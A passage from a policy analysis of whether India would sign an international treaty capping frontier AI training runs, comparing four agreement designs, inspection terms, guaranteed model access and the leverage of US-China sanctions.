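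Many Indian researchers doubt that AI poses an existential danger. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who founded a group on AI ethics, told Waslekar and colleagues that "the existential risk framing will never be central to India's discourse", because the country's problems are biased data, surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers. Srinivasa Chakravarthy of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras compared AI with nuclear energy, a threat people have so far survived. These are only a few interviews, but they fit the ministry's emphasis on applications. A minister who wanted to sign a strict limit would first have to persuade the government's own advisers.

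### Slowing adoption is a separate question

The best-known Indian objection to a slowdown is about adopting AI, not training frontier models. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded the Institute for Human Flourishing, a research body in India, told CNA that slowing adoption was "neither feasible nor desirable". He said most Indian workers are at risk of getting too little AI rather than too much. If India held back alone, foreign companies would still sell AI to Indian customers, and Indian firms and workers would miss the gains.

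He was talking about the use of AI in India. A limit on frontier training would leave existing models in use, so farmers, clinics and small shops could adopt them as fast as they liked. A government could agree with everything he said and still sign the MIRI draft. It could also restrict use while training without limits. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI advisory firm, wants India to slow deployment in hiring, credit, welfare and healthcare, where errors can harm people permanently, but not to slow general adoption.

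A limit on training would mean that Indian users got improved models more slowly, which would be a real loss if the next generation would have been much better at teaching or diagnosis. It might also protect jobs. According to CNA, Indian technology companies are already hiring fewer graduates for the junior coding and support work that AI can do. More capable models would probably replace more of that work, and India has more to lose than most countries because it sells so much of it. Existing models would continue to replace some of it under any treaty.

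### Four kinds of agreement

India's choice depends more on the terms than on whether it supports limits in principle. The table compares four designs for an agreement. The training run sizes come from published estimates, so the American figure is a minimum.

| Design | Largest new run allowed in India | Largest new run allowed to the leaders | What India would give up this decade | Likely answer |
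|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's ranking | 7×10^23 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP or more | Its next generation of models | Refuse |
| High cap | 10^28 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | Almost nothing | Sign |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Its largest planned models and control over its chips | Bargain |
| Access in return for limits | Depends on the cap | Same as India | Same, but with models and computing power in exchange | Sign if it trusts the offer |

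**A freeze at today's ranking** would let each country train models only up to the size it had reached by a fixed date. The NPT has the same design, and India could repeat its objections to that treaty. China might object too, because the largest Chinese training run whose size is public, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, is about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. That could give India a powerful ally in refusing.

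**A high cap**, such as Waslekar's, would require India to give up nothing for about six years. Few inspectors would come to India, because a site would need about 400,000 H100s to reach 10^28 FLOP in a year, even with 8-bit training. Reliance's 120 MW would power about a third of that number. India would gain a voice in the next version of the rules and might claim to have led poorer countries to accept them. The difficulty would be persuading the United States and China to sign.

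**The MIRI draft's low cap** would forbid BharatGen's planned trillion-parameter model. The draft would also limit how much further Indian developers could train other people's models. If they continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP after about 340 billion tokens, an eighth of Nvidia's collection of Indian-language text. They could use the whole collection only on a smaller model.

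India would find inspection harder to accept than the loss of one model, because it would cover universities and companies that had no intention of training a large model. An Executive Council would make the decisions, and its first members would be the United States and China. India could ask for changes on both points, because Scher and colleagues allow the council to grow and expect negotiators to revise their numbers. A seat on the council, neutral inspectors and an exemption for models in Indian languages would remove most of the objections Indian officials are likely to raise. The exemption would be the hardest to get, because every member would want one.

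Phasing in the limits might also help. Scher and colleagues describe a version of the agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds the limits later. India could join the early stages without giving up much.

**Access in return for limits** would have India accept a cap and receive models and computing power from the leading states. At the Mission's prices, renting 10,000 H100s would cost only about $130 million a year. That would give India about as many GPUs as the Mission first planned, and Delhi would not have to subsidize them.

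Access to models would be harder to promise credibly, because the United States used a domestic law to withdraw access in June 2026. A future administration could do the same whatever an earlier one had told India, as happened with the fuel for Tarapur.

India would want terms that hold even if the United States changes its mind. The simplest would be a notice period of perhaps six months before the United States withdraws access, which would give Indian companies time to switch and answer Krishnan's complaint about abruptness. Keeping copies of the models on computers in India would be safer for India, but the United States would be unlikely to hand over a model like Mythos 5 after just keeping it from foreigners on security grounds. A compromise might cover ordinary models but not the most dangerous ones. India would then still have a reason to build its own, because Indian companies felt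 the loss of access most in cyber-defence.

### Would an American and Chinese coalition draw India in?

Scher and colleagues claim that a coalition including the United States and China would probably attract nearly all other states because of the two countries' influence and lead in AI. They expect governments to join once they understand the risks. The coalition could offer hesitant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions and visa bans on those that still refused.

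The NPT, which also came from two rival superpowers, is the closest historical test. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the claim about nearly all states can be true even if India stays outside. Scher and colleagues recognise that this would not be enough for their purposes. They write that a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for only a couple of years before the next developers caught up. India would probably need longer to catch up, because its best models are well behind those of several other countries.

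Persuasion seems unlikely to bring India in, because few of its experts share the fear behind the treaty. A serious accident could change their minds faster than any argument, especially if it happened in India.

Inducements look more promising. India joined the Montreal Protocol after other states agreed to pay, and the United States and China could supply what it asks for on AI, mainly computing power and reliable access. A joint offer would also be harder to dismiss as a Western or Chinese project.

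Sanctions would hurt India badly if both the United States and China took part because, unlike in 1998, India would have no other supplier to turn to. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that India imports nearly 85 per cent of its chips of all kinds, many of them from China. Visa bans would hurt too, since Indians receive about 70 per cent of America's H-1B visas for skilled workers.

But the heaviest sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Foreign companies run 2,117 centres in India with about 2.36 million employees, according to figures CNA cites. American banks and software companies would lose much of their engineering if Washington stopped them from working with Indian staff. American businesses lobbied against the 1998 sanctions, when they had far less at stake. Narrower penalties on chips, advanced models and the companies that run a forbidden training project are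 more credible. They would be enough to stop an Indian frontier project, but they might not persuade India to sign if it had no such project.

Joint leadership by the United States and China could even put India off. Ajay Kumar writes that the two countries cannot write the rules for everyone, and the former ambassador who wants multilateral frontier rules fears that kind of leadership. An Indian government might reject a text the two had settled between themselves but accept much the same limits if it had helped draft them. So it would matter a good deal whether they invited India at the start or presented it with a finished treaty.

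The claim is probably right for most countries, which have no plans to train large models and would lose little by signing. It is more likely to hold for India if China is bound, India has a seat, and the cap is higher or comes with guaranteed access. Even then, agreement might take years, as it did with the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear waiver. In the meantime, Sarvam's chips could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit every week.
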